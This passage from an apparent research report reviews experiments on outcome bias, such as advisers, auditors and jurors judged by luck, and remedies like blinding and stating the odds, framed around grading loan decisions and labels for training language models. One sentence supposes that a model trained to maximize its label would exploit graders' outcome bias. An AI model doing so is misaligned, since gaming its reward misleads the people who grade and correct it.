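where $\delta$ is the bias to be found, with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 on a seven-point scale.

| Bias to be found | Graders per ending |
|---|---|
| 1.1 points (the average gap in the 2023 replication) | 30 |
| 0.5 points | 140 |
| 0.3 points | 390 |
| 0.1 points | 3,500 |

An experiment can therefore be large enough to demonstrate outcome bias but far too small to show that a protocol has nearly removed it. The number of graders needed also depends on the standard deviation of the ratings. With the replication's standard deviation, averaged over the two endings, detecting a difference of 0.3 points would take about 245 graders per ending instead of 390.

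To show that protocol B leaves less bias than protocol A, the experimenter randomizes both the protocol and the ending, and calculates the difference between the two gaps:

$$\hat D=(\bar Y_{A,\text{good}}-\bar Y_{A,\text{bad}})-(\bar Y_{B,\text{good}}-\bar Y_{B,\text{bad}}).$$

This difference-in-differences is noisier because it combines four averages. Detecting a 0.3-point improvement takes about 780 graders in each of four groups, or more than 3,100 in all. If a protocol halves a bias of 1.1 points, detecting the improvement takes about 930 graders in all.

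To compare two protocols, researchers need to test the difference between their biases, not only each bias separately. Suppose that with 150 graders per group, the measured bias is 0.5 points under protocol A and 0.25 under protocol B. The first is statistically significant (2.9 standard errors) and the second is not (1.4). But the difference between them is only about one standard error, which is weak evidence that B is better.

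### One file per grader or several

An experiment needs fewer participants if each grader sees both endings of the same file, because a strict grader is strict both times. Baron and Hershey warned that this design also shrinks the effect, because people remember their first answer. Many of their students said they had repeated it, and 46% of the pairs in the first experiment got equal ratings. Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten preregistered experiments on blame and negligence for *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, and likewise found much larger effects when each participant saw only one ending.

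Graders who see the same decision with both outcomes can work out that the outcome should make no difference. Showing both is useful for learning what graders believe on reflection, but it will probably understate the bias in practice, because a reviewer at a bank sees each loan with only one outcome.

A compromise is to give each grader several files, half with good outcomes and half with bad ones, and never the same file twice. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 62 supervisors of trainee doctors and six cases. On a ten-point scale where 6 is a pass, the same reasoning scored 6.26 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The supervisors' written comments averaged 1.80 negative points per case after a good outcome and 2.35 after a bad one. But about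 97% of all the points in the comments concerned the reasoning process, so anyone reading the comments on a single case would have seen little sign that the outcome had prompted some of the criticism.

Having each grader rate several files can greatly reduce the number of graders needed. Suppose each grader rates six files, and 30% of the variance in the seven-point labels comes from some graders being stricter than others. If all graders are equally biased, about 90 are enough to detect a 0.3-point bias, compared with about 780 when each rates one file. Real graders differ in how biased they are, so more are needed. The results of van Sassen and colleagues imply that individual supervisors' gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. With that much variation, detecting an average gap of 0.3 points on their scale would take about 135 supervisors.

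More graders can't make up for too few files, because outcome bias can vary from file to file. Plaum and colleagues found a 44-point gap on the abdominal case but no significant gap on a headache case with excellent care. If the true bias varies between loan files with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an average over four files has a standard error of at least 0.25 points, however many people rate them. With 20 files, the minimum drops to 0.11 points.

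### Clues to a hidden outcome

To test a blind protocol, the experimenter should change the design by giving the assigned ending to the assistant who prepares the file but not to the grader. If neither saw it, the two groups of graders would read identical files, and their labels could differ only by chance. An assistant who knows about a default may choose more worrying documents or write a gloomier summary, and comparing the two groups' labels can show whether that affects the grading.

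Graders should also guess the ending after labeling the file. If the experimenter assigned good and bad endings with equal probability, regardless of the file's contents, guesses should be right half the time. A reliably higher success rate means that graders had a clue to the ending. Distinguishing a true success rate of 60% from chance takes about 190 independent guesses.

This check is harder to interpret with real outcomes because a good credit analyst can predict defaults better than chance from the application alone. The bank would need to compare the graders' guesses with forecasts that use only information available at the decision date, and investigate when the guesses are more accurate.

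### When the difference is not significant

In one pair of cases in Baron and Hershey's first experiment, the patient chose the heart operation. Ratings of the two cases differed by 0.25 points, and Aiyer and colleagues calculated a standardized effect of 0.21, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.66. That pair alone gave no significant evidence of outcome bias. The replication found an effect of 0.77 on the same case.

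A small test of a loan protocol could mislead in the same way. With 50 graders per ending and a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the test would find a statistically significant effect only about 17% of the time if the true bias were 0.3 points. If the measured gap were 0.2 points, the 95% interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8 points. The upper end, 0.8, is most of the bias that Aiyer and colleagues found in people who knew the outcome.

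To show that the residual bias is small, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. The experimenter chooses the largest acceptable bias in advance, for example 0.3 points, and checks whether the whole 90% interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. If the true bias is zero, the test needs about 430 graders per ending to have 80% power.

Even a narrow interval can mislead if the labels are already near one end of the scale. In Plaum and colleagues' chest pain case, only 8% of physicians who read no outcome called the care adequate, so a bad outcome could lower that figure by at most 8 percentage points. A loan test should include files that graders rate near the middle of the scale when they don't know the outcome.

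## Experiments that hide the outcome from the evaluator

In a few experiments, economists have compared evaluators who know a decision's outcome with evaluators who don't, using investment decisions and small cash payments. In some of them, participants could choose whether the evaluator would see the outcome, and their choices suggest how a bank's blind protocol might fail.

### Paying an adviser before or after the draw

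In *Risk taking by agents* (Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann, 2014), students played adviser and client in the risky-asset game from the running example. The client owned the whole portfolio and could reward the adviser with any amount from a separate 100 points, or with nothing. In 34 pairs, the client chose the reward after seeing how the adviser had divided the portfolio but before the draw. In another 33 pairs, the client also saw the result before choosing. Each pair played five rounds, and each point was worth one euro cent. The clients knew the odds and knew that the adviser could not influence the draw.

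Pollmann and colleagues were interested in the advisers. A later analysis of the same data compared the rewards that clients paid.

| When the client chose the reward | Average reward if the asset paid off | Average reward if it failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | 18.72 | 18.94 | −0.22 |
| After the draw | 28.78 | 10.54 | 18.24 |

Clients who knew the result paid nearly three times as much after good luck as after bad luck. Hiding the result had little effect on the average payment, which was 16.5 points for informed clients and 18.9 for blind ones.

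After a successful draw, each extra point the adviser had put in the risky asset raised the client's reward by about 0.46 points. After a failed draw, the size of the investment made no significant difference. At that rate, an adviser who put in 85 points could expect about 32 points more than one who put in 15 if the asset paid off, and about the same reward if it failed. Informed clients were therefore rewarding advisers for taking more risk, probably without meaning to. The results after failed draws count against the explanation that clients who had just won money simply felt generous, because clients who had lost more should then have given smaller rewards.

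The blind clients' rewards did not depend significantly on the size of the investment either. In terms of a paired-outcome experiment, blinding brought the bias $\hat B$ to zero, but there is no evidence that it raised $\hat Q$, the difference between labels for sound and unsound decisions. Clients differ in how much risk they want, so some may have rewarded caution and others risk-taking, and these preferences would cancel out in the average.

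Blinding also seems to have changed how the advisers invested. In the first round, advisers whom the client could not reward put about 70% of the points in the risky asset. Advisers who could earn a reward put in 50% if the client paid before the draw and 57% if the client paid after it. A separate group investing their own money put in 54%. By the fifth round, advisers paid after the draw still invested about as much as people investing their own money, but those paid before the draw invested significantly less. If people's choices with their own money are a fair guide to what clients want, paying rewards before the draw made advisers too cautious. Each 10 points moved out of the risky asset lowers the expected return by about 1.7 points.

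### Asking about the decision and the result separately

The informed clients may have used their single rating to express opinions of both the decision and the outcome. In a follow-up experiment, 297 adults in the United States imagined that an adviser had put either \$1,500 or \$8,500 of their \$10,000 in the same risky asset. A third read nothing about the result. The others read that the investment had succeeded or failed, then rated their satisfaction with the decision and with the outcome in separate questions that emphasized the difference. The table shows the average ratings of the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7.

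| Amount in the risky asset | No result | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,500 | 4.39 | 5.58 | 4.54 |
| \$8,500 | 2.39 | 4.85 | 1.73 |

Participants distinguished between the two questions to some extent, since the result changed their ratings of the outcome more than their ratings of the decision. But it still shifted the decision rating by about 1 point for the small investment and 3 points for the large one. People who read no result rated the small investment 2 points higher than the large one. Yet the large investment got a slightly higher rating after a success than the small one did after a failure.

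Most of the shift came from good luck. A failure did not significantly change the rating of the small investment, and it lowered the rating of the large one, which was already near the bottom of the scale, by only 0.66 points. People who read no result may also have expected a failure, since the asset fails two times in three. Whatever the reason, the more common problem in this experiment was leniency toward reckless decisions that happened to work, and a lender who worries only about reviewers punishing defaults would miss it.

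### Clients who had said what they wanted

Unlike those two experiments, another follow-up, with 324 participants in Heidelberg, required clients to decide beforehand what a good decision would be. Clients first stated the share of risky assets implied by each of five investment styles, from "very conservative" to "aggressive growth", and then each chose one. An adviser who knew the client's chosen style then invested €10 in the risky-asset game. Finally, the client saw the request, the amount invested and the result together, and sent the adviser one of four messages, from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" with the decision.

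On a scale from −2 to 2, clients whose advisers had followed their request rated them 1.6 on average after a success and 0.6 after a failure. Clients whose advisers had not followed it gave average ratings of 1.1 and −0.2. Clients therefore rated a lucky adviser who ignored their request significantly higher than an unlucky one who followed it. After a success, following the request made no significant difference to the rating.

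All these clients knew the result, so the experiment tests a written standard, not blinding. The standard was also somewhat vague. Clients had to judge for themselves whether the amount matched the style they had asked for, and by the clients' own earlier definitions, more than half of the advisers had chosen an amount that didn't match. A bank's lending policy is often more precise than "balanced" or "growth", but a reviewer who sees the policy alongside the repayment record is in much the same position as these clients.

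### Fines for bad luck

Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, studied punishment instead of reward, in a game where more effort was plainly better. The instructions called the participants Green and Blue players, but it is easier to think of them as a worker and an employer. The employer wins \$6 if a die lands on a winning number, and starts with one such number. The worker can buy up to four more for the employer at \$0.50 each, so with $x$ purchases the chance of winning is

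$$P(\text{win})=\frac{1+x}{6}.$$

Each number the worker buys costs the worker \$0.50 and is worth \$1 to the employer on average. The employer always sees how many numbers the worker bought, and can then fine the worker up to \$4, at a cost of \$0.25 per dollar fined. In the main experiment, 266 students at two American universities played 13 rounds with changing partners.

Some employers saw the die before setting the fine, some saw it only after, and some could choose when to see it. The table shows how much an extra purchase and a winning roll each reduced the fine.

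| When the employer saw the die | Reduction for one more purchase | Reduction for a winning roll |
|---|---|---|
| Before setting the fine | \$0.36 | \$0.67 |
| Could choose to see it before | \$0.07 | \$0.29 |
| After setting the fine | \$0.57 | about zero |

Employers who saw the die first rewarded good luck as much as 1.9 extra purchases, or 1.4 standard deviations of effort, and so treated unlucky workers as if they had made much less effort.

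This experiment offers some evidence that blinding also makes labels follow the decision more closely. In their introduction, Brownback and Kuhn describe fines as twice as responsive to effort when luck was hidden. Their regression shows a smaller difference, 58%, which is only marginally significant (p = 0.08). They assigned conditions by session rather than by player, and a test that accounts for this gives p = 0.13. With 33 employers in each group, the improvement is plausible but not established.

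Fines also affected workers' effort in the next round. Each extra dollar of fine raised the next round's purchases by 0.12 if the worker had bought fewer than four numbers, but lowered them by about 0.2 if the worker had already bought all four. Punishing a hard worker for an unlucky roll was therefore unfair and also reduced later effort.

### Employers who chose to look

Employers in the middle row of the table could have avoided the bias by not looking at the die until they had set the fine. They would have lost little by waiting, since they would see the result at the end of the round anyway. But nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked even when it cost \$0.25. Oddly, when the experimenters offered them \$0.25 to look, only 70% did.

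Giving employers the option to stay blind did not improve the fines. Their fines responded less than half as strongly to luck as those of employers who always saw the die, but the response to effort nearly disappeared. The effort response, \$0.07 per purchase, was significantly weaker than in either of the other groups and could not be distinguished from zero. A winning roll therefore affected the fine as much as about four purchases did, compared with 1.9 for employers who always saw the die. The figure of four is rough because both estimates behind it are imprecise.

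In *Exploring Preferences for 'Blinding' One's Own Judgment*, Fath (2020) found that evaluators also often chose to see other kinds of biasing information, even though they acknowledged that they should not see it and that it would probably bias them. In a later review of this research, *Self-blinding and the benefits of willful ignorance*, Fath, Zhang and Larrick (2025) point to curiosity and mistaken beliefs about how useful the information is. Fath (2020) also found that prompting people to reflect before they choose can lead more of them to stay blind. A bank that controls the files can more simply withhold the repayment record from the reviewer until the grade is final.

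### Workers who chose what to show

In another condition, the worker saw the die roll first and decided whether the employer would see it before setting the fine. Workers showed 85% of winning rolls and 46% of losing ones. 64% of workers paid \$0.25 to show a win when there was a charge for doing so, and 40% gave up a payment of \$0.25 to keep a loss hidden. In a survey afterwards, 70% said they had revealed results because they thought good luck would reduce the fine.

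Showing a win did reduce the fine, by \$0.44, while showing a loss raised it by an insignificant \$0.10. The employers had been told only that they might see the roll, and did not know that the worker decided whether they would.

If an employer did know, a hidden result would itself be a clue. Workers bought about two numbers on average, which gives an even chance of winning. At the disclosure rates above, the chance that an undisclosed roll was a loss is

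$$P(\text{loss}\mid\text{hidden})=\frac{0.5\times0.54}{0.5\times0.54+0.5\times0.15}\approx78\%.$$

A protocol that lets loan officers choose when to mention repayment therefore doesn't blind the reviewer, who would know about many of the good results and could guess most of the bad ones. Brownback and Kuhn describe a similar danger with financial advisers, who could choose to report a portfolio's performance only when the market has been rising. To prevent this, a bank has to withhold the outcome from every file and have someone other than the loan officer prepare the files.

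### Reviewers with nothing at stake

An employer may punish a worker for bad luck out of disappointment at missing out on \$6, or out of resentment that the worker now has more money. An independent reviewer has neither reason. Brownback and Kuhn recruited 99 people online and showed each of them 16 combinations of effort and luck. The die roll did not affect their own earnings, but they could give up some of their money to fine the worker.

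The outsiders fined workers \$0.28 less after a winning roll and \$0.20 less for each extra purchase. Brownback and Kuhn conclude that the outsiders were as biased as the employers, since luck affected fines as much as 1.4 standard deviations of effort did in both groups. However, a winning roll had the same effect as 1.4 extra purchases among the outsiders and 1.9 among the employers, so the outsiders may have been somewhat less biased. Each outsider also judged both lucky and unlucky workers, which tends to understate outcome bias. Either way, a bank that replaces the loan officer's manager with an outside reviewer, but still sends the reviewer the repayment record, should expect much of the bias to remain.

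Outsiders who could choose whether to see the die also tended to look, though less often than employers did. When looking was free, 72% looked, and when it cost money, 22% paid. One encouraging difference Brownback and Kuhn report is that outsiders with this choice avoided basing their fines on luck.

Luck also affected what people believed about the worker. Another 100 participants saw a worker's purchases and roll from one round, and could win \$1 by guessing how many numbers that worker bought on average over all 13 rounds. A winning roll raised their guesses by 0.16 purchases, although it added no information to the purchases they could already see. Brownback and Kuhn interpret this as evidence that people think lucky workers work harder in general. If loan reviewers make the same mistake, hiding the outcome of the current loan may not be enough. A reviewer who remembers that an officer's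 last loan defaulted could rate the officer's next loan lower, so the file should probably omit the officer's name too.

### When the worse choice usually wins

Outcome bias does the most harm when a worse option usually has the better outcome. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) reports an experiment designed around such cases. An adviser picks one of two lotteries for a client, who sees the payoffs of both and then decides whether to award a bonus. In this example, three equally likely states determine the payoffs.

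| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | £19.98 | £10.76 | £1.54 | £10.76 |
| Worse | £1.09 | £19.53 | £10.31 | £10.31 |

The better lottery has a higher best payoff, a higher middle payoff and a higher lowest payoff, each by 45 pence. But the worse lottery pays more in two states out of three. In Loewenfeld's model, the client judges the better lottery's advantage in state $s$ as

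$$\lambda\,(x_s-y_s)+(1-\lambda)\,(\bar x-\bar y),$$

where $x_s$ and $y_s$ are the payoffs of the better and worse lotteries in that state, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are their averages. (The full model allows the client to value money unevenly.) The weight $\lambda$ is the client's outcome bias, and the client awards the bonus if the adviser picked the lottery that looks better by this measure.

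In states 2 and 3, the worse lottery pays £8.77 more, so the client will reward the wrong choice in those states if $\lambda$ is above 0.45/(8.77 + 0.45), or 4.9%. With such a client, an adviser has a 2/3 chance of a bonus for picking the worse lottery and a 1/3 chance for picking the better one. If the client must decide on the bonus before seeing the state, $\lambda$ is in effect zero and the better lottery always earns the bonus.

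Clients in such experiments rewarded the worse lottery more often, even though they preferred the better one for themselves. Loewenfeld reports that advisers expected this, yet most still picked the better lottery. Strategically sophisticated advisers were more likely to pick the worse lottery when they thought it would pay them. Loewenfeld therefore suggests that the problem may be most serious with people such as fund managers and chief executives. A model trained to maximize its label would presumably exploit the bias too.

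Loewenfeld also estimated $\lambda$ for individual clients and found that nearly all were either almost fully biased or almost fully unbiased. If professional reviewers divide in the same way, a moderate average bias could come from a minority who grade almost entirely by results. A lender might then gain a lot by testing reviewers with paired outcomes and reassigning the biased ones. However, nobody has yet shown that reviewers who are unbiased on one kind of file are also unbiased on others.

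### From a single number to a loan file

In all these experiments, the evaluator sees a decision simple enough to take in at a glance, such as 85 points, two purchases or one of two lotteries. The experiments therefore do not measure how much an incomplete file impairs a blind reviewer's judgment. Their participants also could not guess a hidden result from the material they saw, whereas a reviewer of a 2019 loan might.

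When a loan file is long, a reviewer who knows that the loan defaulted may search it harder and find a real weakness that a blind reviewer would miss. The reviewer might also find harmless details that look ominous only in hindsight. The experiments could not test either effect because they gave evaluators nothing to search.

The evaluators were mostly students and online participants playing for a few euros or dollars. The anesthesiologists in Caplan and colleagues' study had training and reputations to protect, as professional reviewers do, and still responded strongly to outcomes. It is less clear whether professionals would choose not to look at a result, or how much better their grades would be without it.

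A lender could study this by extending the loan test described earlier. In half of the files, it would plant a weakness that a careful officer should have caught. It could then compare how many planted weaknesses reviewers found, and how many sound files they wrongly marked down, when they knew the loan's outcome and when they didn't.

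## Experiments on evaluators who already know the outcome

Evaluators often know the outcome before anyone can blind them to it. A credit manager knows which of the department's loans defaulted, and jurors in a negligence case know that somebody was hurt. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to reduce the outcome's influence on such evaluators. Asking them to rate the decision and the result separately was not enough in the follow-up to Pollmann and colleagues' experiment.

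### Instructions to ignore the outcome

Warning evaluators about hindsight bias takes almost no effort. *Debiasing the Outcome Effect* (Clarkson, Emby and Watt, 2002) tested several warnings on people judging an auditor in a negligence lawsuit. The plainest, which defined hindsight bias and mentioned that researchers had found it in jurors, had only a weak effect. A stronger version, reprinted in *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022), explained that jurors know things the auditor could not have known, such as that a recession later deepened, and called using this knowledge "certainly inappropriate and unfair". This version significantly reduced the outcome effect, as did instructions that stressed the gravity of the judgment.

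The stronger version may have worked because it explained why the outcome was irrelevant. Most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication thought the outcome should count, and a warning about bias gives such people no reason to change their minds. A bank could write a similar instruction for each loan: "The borrower's main customer went bankrupt in June. The officer approved the loan in March and could not have known."

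Plain warnings also failed in two other experiments that Conklin describes. In one, mock jurors in a negligence case read that hindsight is always 20/20 and that they should think of other ways events could have gone. In the other, mock jurors deciding whether an invention had been obvious read an instruction to avoid hindsight.

Conklin suspected that these warnings came too late, after participants had already read the facts. To test this, Conklin gave 132 online participants one of two injury cases, and half of them read a warning before the case. Those who read the warning put the likelihood of injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others (p = 0.007). But nobody read the warning after the facts, so the result doesn't show that timing made the difference. Every participant also knew that the injury had happened, and without a group that didn't know, we can't tell whether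 41.9% is unbiased, too high or too low. The warning told participants that people overestimate such probabilities, so some may have lowered their answers to comply.

### Audits that find nothing

Auditors face a problem much like a loan officer's. A staff auditor who notices something odd in a client's accounts should investigate, but the work takes extra hours whether or not it uncovers an error. In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) asked 89 audit seniors, who supervise such staff, to rate a fictional subordinate called Sam, who noticed that a division's revenue had risen by 7% while its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about 20%. Sam ran more tests and went over budget. The tests uncovered a significant misstatement in one version and none in the other.

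On a scale from −5 to 5, where 0 meant "met expectations", the seniors rated Sam 3.26 when the investigation found a misstatement and 1.65 when it found none. The gap is almost one standard deviation. Part of it may be legitimate, since the question asked about Sam's overall performance rather than the decision to investigate.

About half the seniors also saw a note in the budget file that explained why Sam had investigated, citing the figures and the relevant auditing standards. The gap was 1.68 points with the note and 1.54 without it. The note may have made seniors more willing to accept the extra hours as normal when Sam found nothing, but it didn't raise their ratings. The result is imprecise because each of the four groups had only about 22 seniors. The 95% interval for the note's effect on the gap, from a difference-in-differences calculation, runs from a reduction of about 1.3 points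 to an increase of about 1.6. A large benefit is still unlikely, because Brazel and colleagues report three studies in which they failed to reduce the outcome effect.

Their work built on a 2016 experiment by Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart with 96 seniors from one firm. The researchers varied how much Sam had consulted the supervisor about the problem and how strongly the client's audit committee supported the auditors. Neither removed the effect. With moderate consultation, the ratings were 3.18 and 1.69, almost the same as in 2019.

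Similar remedies worked better in two other accounting experiments. In one, which used a capital budgeting task, Brown and colleagues found a smaller outcome effect among evaluators who had been involved in the decision process. Perhaps a supervisor who helps make a decision understands the reasons better than one who only hears about it. But that supervisor also has a motive to defend the decision, so a bank that used this remedy might replace one bias with another.

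The second experiment, by Fisher and colleagues, is closer to credit because it used a bankruptcy prediction task. Evaluators who could see how the other person had reached the prediction showed a smaller outcome effect. This seems to conflict with the failure of the written note about Sam, but that note may have added little new information because all the seniors had already read about the odd figures and Sam's response. A loan reviewer who starts with only a credit score and a repayment record might learn much more from the officer's reasons.

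Researchers also disagree about whether supervisors punish bad luck or reward good luck. Brazel and colleagues describe the lower rating as a penalty, although it was still above "met expectations". Marshall, Mullis and colleagues ran two experiments with practicing auditors to separate the effects of investigating, finding a misstatement and going over budget. They conclude that supervisors reward staff who find a misstatement and don't penalize those who find nothing. If they are right, a remedy that only protects unlucky staff will leave much of the problem unsolved.

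### Thinking about the subordinate's position

Brown and Millar (2023), in *A matter of perspective*, tried to reduce the effect by having supervisors imagine themselves in the staff auditor's position. Owen Brown describes the method in Mitchael's *A Mile in Their Shoes*. One group of supervisors evaluated the subordinate as usual, while the other first thought about the subordinate's experience and challenges and wrote a few notes.

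According to a conference abstract, also titled *A Matter of Perspective*, supervisors who did the exercise gave higher ratings to staff who had investigated properly but found nothing. They were equally likely to rate the work "above expectations" whether or not it had uncovered a misstatement.

The subordinate in this scenario had done good work, so a higher rating was more accurate. According to the abstract, the improvement came partly from empathy, which could also raise the ratings of careless work. If so, the exercise would reduce both the bias $\hat B$ and $\hat Q$, the gap between sound and unsound decisions.

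### Stating the odds or describing the other ending

Kneer and Skoczeń tested several remedies on the same two stories. In the first, a farmer spends money meant for flood protection on new kitchens in the workers' lodgings. Either no flood comes, or a sudden storm floods the lodgings and kills three people. In the second, a driver speeds through an intersection on a usually deserted highway and either meets nobody or injures another driver. The table shows how much the bad ending raised ratings of blame and deserved punishment, in standard deviations.

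| Remedy | Blame, flood | Blame, driver | Punishment, flood | Punishment, driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| Estimate the risk before learning the ending | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Read both possible endings, then learn which occurred | 0.48 | not significant | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Read an expert's estimate of the risk | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

Estimating the risk before learning the outcome did not significantly reduce the effect in the flood story, and a reviewer who already knows the outcome can't do this. Reading both endings roughly halved the effect compared with that experiment's own untreated group, in which the flood raised blame by 0.94. This is a larger reduction than the table suggests.

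In the last row, an expert witness stated that the chance of a flood had been 5%. Ratings of the farmer's negligence then no longer differed significantly between the endings. Some of the effect on blame remained, probably through Baron and Hershey's direct path from outcome to evaluation. More than half of the participants still put the probability above 5%. A loan reviewer who reads that a borrower had a 3% probability of default may likewise think it was higher.

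Other attempts to make people consider alternative endings have had mixed results. Conklin cites several successes outside the law, beginning in 1977. In legal settings, the method helped mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of different outcomes, but it did not help practicing state judges. The negligence instruction that failed also asked jurors to think of alternatives. Kneer and Skoczeń wrote out the other ending in full, which may work better than asking people to imagine one. For a defaulted loan, a bank could add a short account of the same borrower repaying on time.

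### Advice that identifies the best choice

An evaluator who is unsure whether a decision was good may judge it by its outcome. Bachmann (2018), in *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?*, tested whether financial advice could prevent this by removing the uncertainty. The retirement-income group Alliance for Lifetime Income summarizes the design in *Can Financial Professionals Help Clients Learn Better from the Outcomes of Past Decisions?* (2021). Students at the University of Zurich chose among four investments in each of four rounds. One investment was always better than the others, but chance determined whether the payoff was high, neutral or low. Some students chose alone, while others were advised to choose the best investment and given an explanation.

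Students who chose alone rated their own reasoning lower after a low payoff than after a neutral one. Among students who received advice, ratings of the advice and of their own reasoning stayed about the same across all three payoffs. Although these students understood that a low payoff was bad luck, it made them less willing to make the same choice again, and their willingness dropped more than that of students without advice.

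The wording of a label may therefore affect how much outcome bias it contains. Asking "Would you approve this loan again?" instead of "Was this approval sound?" may invite the reaction that Bachmann found. Bachmann also designed the investments so that one was clearly best, which gave the advice an advantage that a bank's reviewers would lack. Students who chose alone could reasonably wonder after a loss whether they had missed the best investment. The experiment shows that a known correct answer can help people judge their own decisions, but it did not test reviewers judging someone else's.

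For the 3% loan, the nearest equivalent to the advice is a note that approval is profitable at any probability of default below 4.8%.

### Two decisions side by side

Graders who label training data for language models usually compare two answers. Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found in *Overcoming the outcome bias* that comparison can make outcome bias worse. Their participants evaluated a person with fair intentions whose actions led to a bad outcome, a person with selfish intentions whose actions led to a good outcome, or both together.

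In Sezer and colleagues' first experiment, participants who saw both people focused more on outcomes than those who saw only one, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In two further experiments, participants who saw only one person gave more weight to intentions, both when rewarding or punishing that person and when judging the value of dealing with them again. In a fourth experiment, participants recommended how to allocate funds to investment managers. Those who evaluated the managers separately were less biased by outcomes than those who compared them.

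In the last experiment, Sezer and colleagues drew participants' attention to intentions before revealing the outcomes. This helped participants overcome the bias when they were comparing two individuals, and Sezer and colleagues infer that comparison had made it harder to attend to intentions.

Francesca Gino was one of the four authors, and other researchers have questioned the data in some of Gino's other papers. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record the sources of their data, the other three authors state that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of the five experiments. In a message dated August 2023, Ting Zhang adds that only Zhang and Ovul Sezer had access to the surveys and data files, and that they did all the analysis. Max Bazerman and Sezer also attest to this. The website lists "N/A" for whether the co-authors have the raw data and for whether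 data for reproducing the results are available.

Unlike Sezer and colleagues, Kneer and Skoczeń found smaller outcome effects when participants saw both endings side by side. For blame in the flood story, the effect was 0.49 standard deviations instead of 0.70. But their two farmers had made the same decision and differed only in luck, while the people in Sezer and colleagues' experiments also differed in their intentions, and the one with worse intentions had the better result.

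Preference labels resemble the second case, because two loan files or stock recommendations normally differ in quality as well as outcome. Suppose a developer pairs a sound approval at a 3% probability of default with an unsound one at 8%. If the defaults are independent, the sound loan defaults and the unsound one is repaid in only 2.8% of pairs. But if the developer keeps only pairs with different outcomes, perhaps because they seem more informative, that share rises to 26%. Graders who preferred whichever loan was repaid would label all of that 26% incorrectly.

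Developers could instead have graders score each file alone and derive the preference from the two scores. This would make grading somewhat less consistent, though averaging several graders' scores would partly offset that. The finding also may not fully carry over to credit decisions, because Sezer and colleagues contrasted fair people with selfish ones, and a grader may find it harder to tell a careful credit analysis from a careless one.

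### Which remedies have the best evidence

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they work, which does not always match the size of their effect.

| Remedy | Results | Main participants |
|---|---|---|
| Consider the other ending | Worked in two stories and in earlier studies by other researchers; failed with judges and in one jury instruction | Online participants, mock jurors, judges |
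| State the original odds | Worked in two stories, both tested by the same researchers | Online participants |
| Evaluate one person at a time | Worked in several experiments in a single paper | People judging others' intentions |
| Explain why the outcome is irrelevant, or stress the gravity of the judgment | Worked in one experiment | Mock jurors |
| Take the subordinate's perspective | Worked in one study | Auditors |
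| Show the decision process | Worked for bankruptcy predictions; a written note failed with auditors | Evaluators of predictions, auditors |
| Involve the evaluator beforehand | Worked for capital budgeting; consultation failed with auditors | Evaluators of budgeting decisions, auditors |
| Give a plain warning | Weak or no effect in three legal settings | Mock jurors |

Only the first of these remedies has worked in studies by several independent research groups, and it has also clearly failed in some tests. The evidence that plain warnings fail is stronger than the evidence that most other remedies work. The table omits financial advice because Bachmann studied people judging their own choices, and Conklin's early warning because there was no unbiased estimate to compare it with.

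A bank could easily combine the first two remedies by stating the 3% estimate in the file and describing both repayment and default before the reviewer grades the loan. Some bias would probably remain. Even with the expert's estimate, the outcome still shifted blame by about 0.4 standard deviations in both stories, whereas blinding left no measurable bias in Pollmann and colleagues' experiment.

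## Decision journals and accountability for process

An estimate of the original odds can help a later reviewer only if someone recorded it, as a loan officer or trader does in a decision journal. Grading a bank's loan officers on their journal entries may also change how they make decisions, but that effect needs separate evidence.

### An entry for the 3% loan

The author Annie Duke advises people to write down, before they see the outcome, what they believe, why, and how sure they are, as Bui (2026) recounts in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. Someone grading a loan decision also needs to know which options the officer considered, since an approval can be judged only against those options. The entry below adds a line for anything the officer knows that isn't in the file.

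| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve 100 for one year (March 4, 10:42) |
| Options considered | Approve 100; approve 60; refuse |
| Reasons for | Revenue has risen for three years; cash covers five months of repayments |
| Reasons against | One customer accounts for 40% of sales |
| Known but not in the file | The borrower said by phone that this customer's contract is up for renewal in September |
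| Probability of default | 3%: 2% if the customer renews (85% likely), 9% if not |
| Expected profit | 1.85; positive at any PD below 4.8% |
| What would change the decision | News before the payout that the customer is leaving |
| Review dates | September 30 and the following March 4 |

The reasons deliberately come before the probability. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence supporting an answer they have already chosen. In their study, participants listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing one and stating a probability.

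An entry for a trade would give a range of returns, such as a 90% range for the next 12 months, instead of a PD. In the running example, the odds of the risky asset are already known, so the adviser's entry should focus on the client. If the adviser records the client's wealth and attitude to losses before the draw, nobody can adjust them afterwards to fit the result.

The bank must also be able to show that nobody edited the entry. It can calculate a cryptographic hash of the entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send it to another department the same day. The bank should also number entries and include refusals. Otherwise an officer could write one entry predicting repayment and another predicting default, and later produce whichever looked better.

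### Grading the entry

A grader who doesn't know whether the borrower repaid starts with the decision file and estimates the probability of default (PD) before looking at the officer's figure, because seeing that figure first might influence the estimate. The grader then checks the facts and the arithmetic. Here, 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 9% is 3.05%, so the officer's 3% follows from the officer's assumptions.

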